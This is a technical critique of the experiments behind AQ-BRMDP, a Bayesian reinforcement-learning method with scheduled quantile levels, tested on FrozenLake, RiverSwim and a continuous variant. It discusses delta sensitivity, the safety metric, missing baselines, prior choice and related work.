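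AQ-BRMDP generally had the highest 0.1-quantile at both failure rates. The measure also applies to agents that do not use quantiles, such as Continuing PSRL.

Each agent's posterior is based on its own data, so an agent can score higher because it has collected more data about its usual route, even if its policy is no safer. For the delivery robot, the 0.1-quantile for always touring is 3.4 after eight tours and 4.5 after eighty with the same success rate, although the policy and its true value of 5 have not changed. A lucky run of early successes also raises the score.

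The researchers know the true environment, so they could have compared the true values of the policies directly. The worst tenth of the 100 runs at each time would show how badly each method can do early on. They could also have evaluated all the policies under the same posterior.

The main argument for a low quantile concerns early learning, so the timing of the measurements also matters. If about half the pairs are still untried, the quantile level for an untried action rises above its floor after about 420 steps and passes the median after about 600. With a measurement every 200 steps, only the first few measurements fall in the period when AQ-BRMDP is cautious about untried actions.

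### Sensitivity to the schedule

Song and colleagues varied $\delta$, which controls how long the levels stay low, on standard FrozenLake without the shortcut. They again used 100 runs for each setting. The last column below is calculated from the schedule's formula, assuming that half the pairs are untried and that pseudo-episodes are of average length.

| δ | Final regret | Steps before an untried action leaves the floor |
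|---|---|---|
| 5 | 297.2 | about 230 |
| 10 | 291.4 | about 420 |
| 15 | 287.8 | about 580 |

Tripling $\delta$ reduced regret by 3.2%, although it also triples the term for failures of optimism in the bound on true regret. An upper bound can rise while actual regret falls, and this bound is far above any regret the agent could have in 4,500 steps. The result shows that the bound is not useful for choosing $\delta$ for runs of this length. The researchers conclude that the algorithm is not very sensitive to $\delta$ in the range they tested. They give no margins of error for the three totals, so the small downward trend could be partly chance.

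The range is also narrow in that, at all three settings, a state-action pair with an average number of visits stays at the floor throughout the run. The test therefore varies only how soon the agent becomes optimistic about neglected actions. The value that matches PSRL's regret rate, $1/\sqrt{SA}$, is 0.125 for this grid, one fortieth of the lowest value tested. Testing that value, which removes the early caution about untried actions, would have shown how much this caution helps or hurts.

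FrozenLake is also a mild test of sensitivity to $\delta$, because the agent slips onto neighbouring squares and gathers varied data even when it is cautious. In RiverSwim, the agent has to leave the start deliberately, and a larger $\delta$ delays this. The effect of $\delta$ could be much larger in RiverSwim, which the sensitivity study does not include.

### Continuous positions

In the continuous version of FrozenLake, the agent moves on a square field four units wide, with holes and a goal in the same places as on the grid. An ordinary move covers between 0.75 and 1.25 units.

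Song and colleagues trained the network of action values by neural fitted Q iteration. At each replanning, the agent samples states, calculates a backup for every action with its current network, and trains the network to reproduce these backups. It then repeats the process with the updated network. The network is small, with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output per action, and training continues from the previous network each time. The PSRL baseline uses the backup under a single posterior draw instead of the posterior quantile.

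AQ-BRMDP again had lower regret than PSRL. Its runs averaged 21.2 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 5.5 minutes for PSRL, mainly because estimating quantiles takes extra computation. The longer computation may be worthwhile if real steps are slow or expensive, but in a fast simulator PSRL could take many more steps in the same time.

This experiment shows that the method can work with a neural network, but it is a weaker test of learning under uncertainty, because the agent knows the form of the movement model and has to learn only a few numbers. Every ordinary move, anywhere on the field, gives information about the same slipping probabilities. After 300 such moves, the posterior standard deviation for the chance of moving in the intended direction is about 0.03. But the agent learns about the chance of leaving a hole only by falling into one.

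The comparison also omits the fixed quantile levels tested on the grid, so it cannot separate the benefit of changing the level from the benefit of using a low one.

### What the comparisons leave open

The most important gap is that the tests include no fixed level above 0.5. AQ-BRMDP does well in the ten-state river because it becomes optimistic about neglected actions, which the three fixed-level agents never do. An agent fixed at 0.9 might also have reached the far end. With ten states and no data, it values an untried action at about 2.0, three times as much as an agent at the median does. The results therefore show that low fixed levels fail in RiverSwim, but not that the level has to change.

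There is also no test of a fixed level of 0.2, the schedule's minimum. Comparing it with the schedule would have shown directly what raising the levels adds in each environment.

The schedule combines a factor for elapsed time with one for relative visit counts. Song and colleagues did not test it without visit counts, but the result for the finite environments follows from their formula. With their values of $\delta$, the time factor alone would keep every level at 0.2 for all 4,500 steps, the same as a fixed level. The improvement in RiverSwim must therefore depend on the visit counts. It is unclear whether the time factor contributes anything, but this could be tested with a schedule that used only visit counts.

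The choice of baselines further limits the conclusions. Song and colleagues did not include an optimistic algorithm, although Bayes-UCBVI and EUBRL also explore without following a single random draw. UCRL2's poor results on RiverSwim in 2013 are weak evidence about these newer methods. Song and colleagues also left out online robust algorithms, so their experiments do not test their objection that exploration bonuses undo early caution. BRPS, which Wang and Zhou had already tried on a different version of FrozenLake, would have been another natural baseline.

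The researchers also chose $\delta$ separately for each environment, and they give no rule for choosing it in a new environment when early caution matters. Continuing PSRL also has settings, but they tied the time between its draws to the discount factor and used the same uniform prior in every finite environment. That prior may have been a poor choice for continuing PSRL.

In their RiverSwim tests, Xu and colleagues gave each possible next state a Dirichlet parameter of $1/S$, while the uniform prior here gives each a parameter of 1. For an untried action in the ten-state river, the smaller parameters raise the standard deviation of the probability of reaching the far end from 0.09 to 0.21. Draws from that prior vary more, so the agent has more reason to explore early. AQ-BRMDP might also benefit from the smaller parameters, and only a test with several priors could show which algorithm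 gains more.

The largest finite environment has 16 states and four actions. All the environments are fixed, whereas the regret theorem concerns an average over environments drawn from the prior. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* included a test on random environments with ten states and five actions, drawn from the agent's prior. Running AQ-BRMDP on such environments would measure the quantity that the theorem bounds and make it harder to tune the schedule to one problem.

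As of early December 2026, there is no known replication of these experiments by another group and no published follow-up to AQ-BRMDP. The nearest independent work is *DRL-ORA*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, also published in 2026. Its agent adjusts its epistemic risk level during learning by solving an optimization problem online, using a "follow the leader" type of method that favours whichever level would have worked best on the data so far. In several classes of tasks, it did better than methods with fixed risk levels or hand-designed schedules. This supports changing the level during learning, but suggests that a formula fixed in advance, like the one in AQ-BRMDP, may not be the best way to do it.
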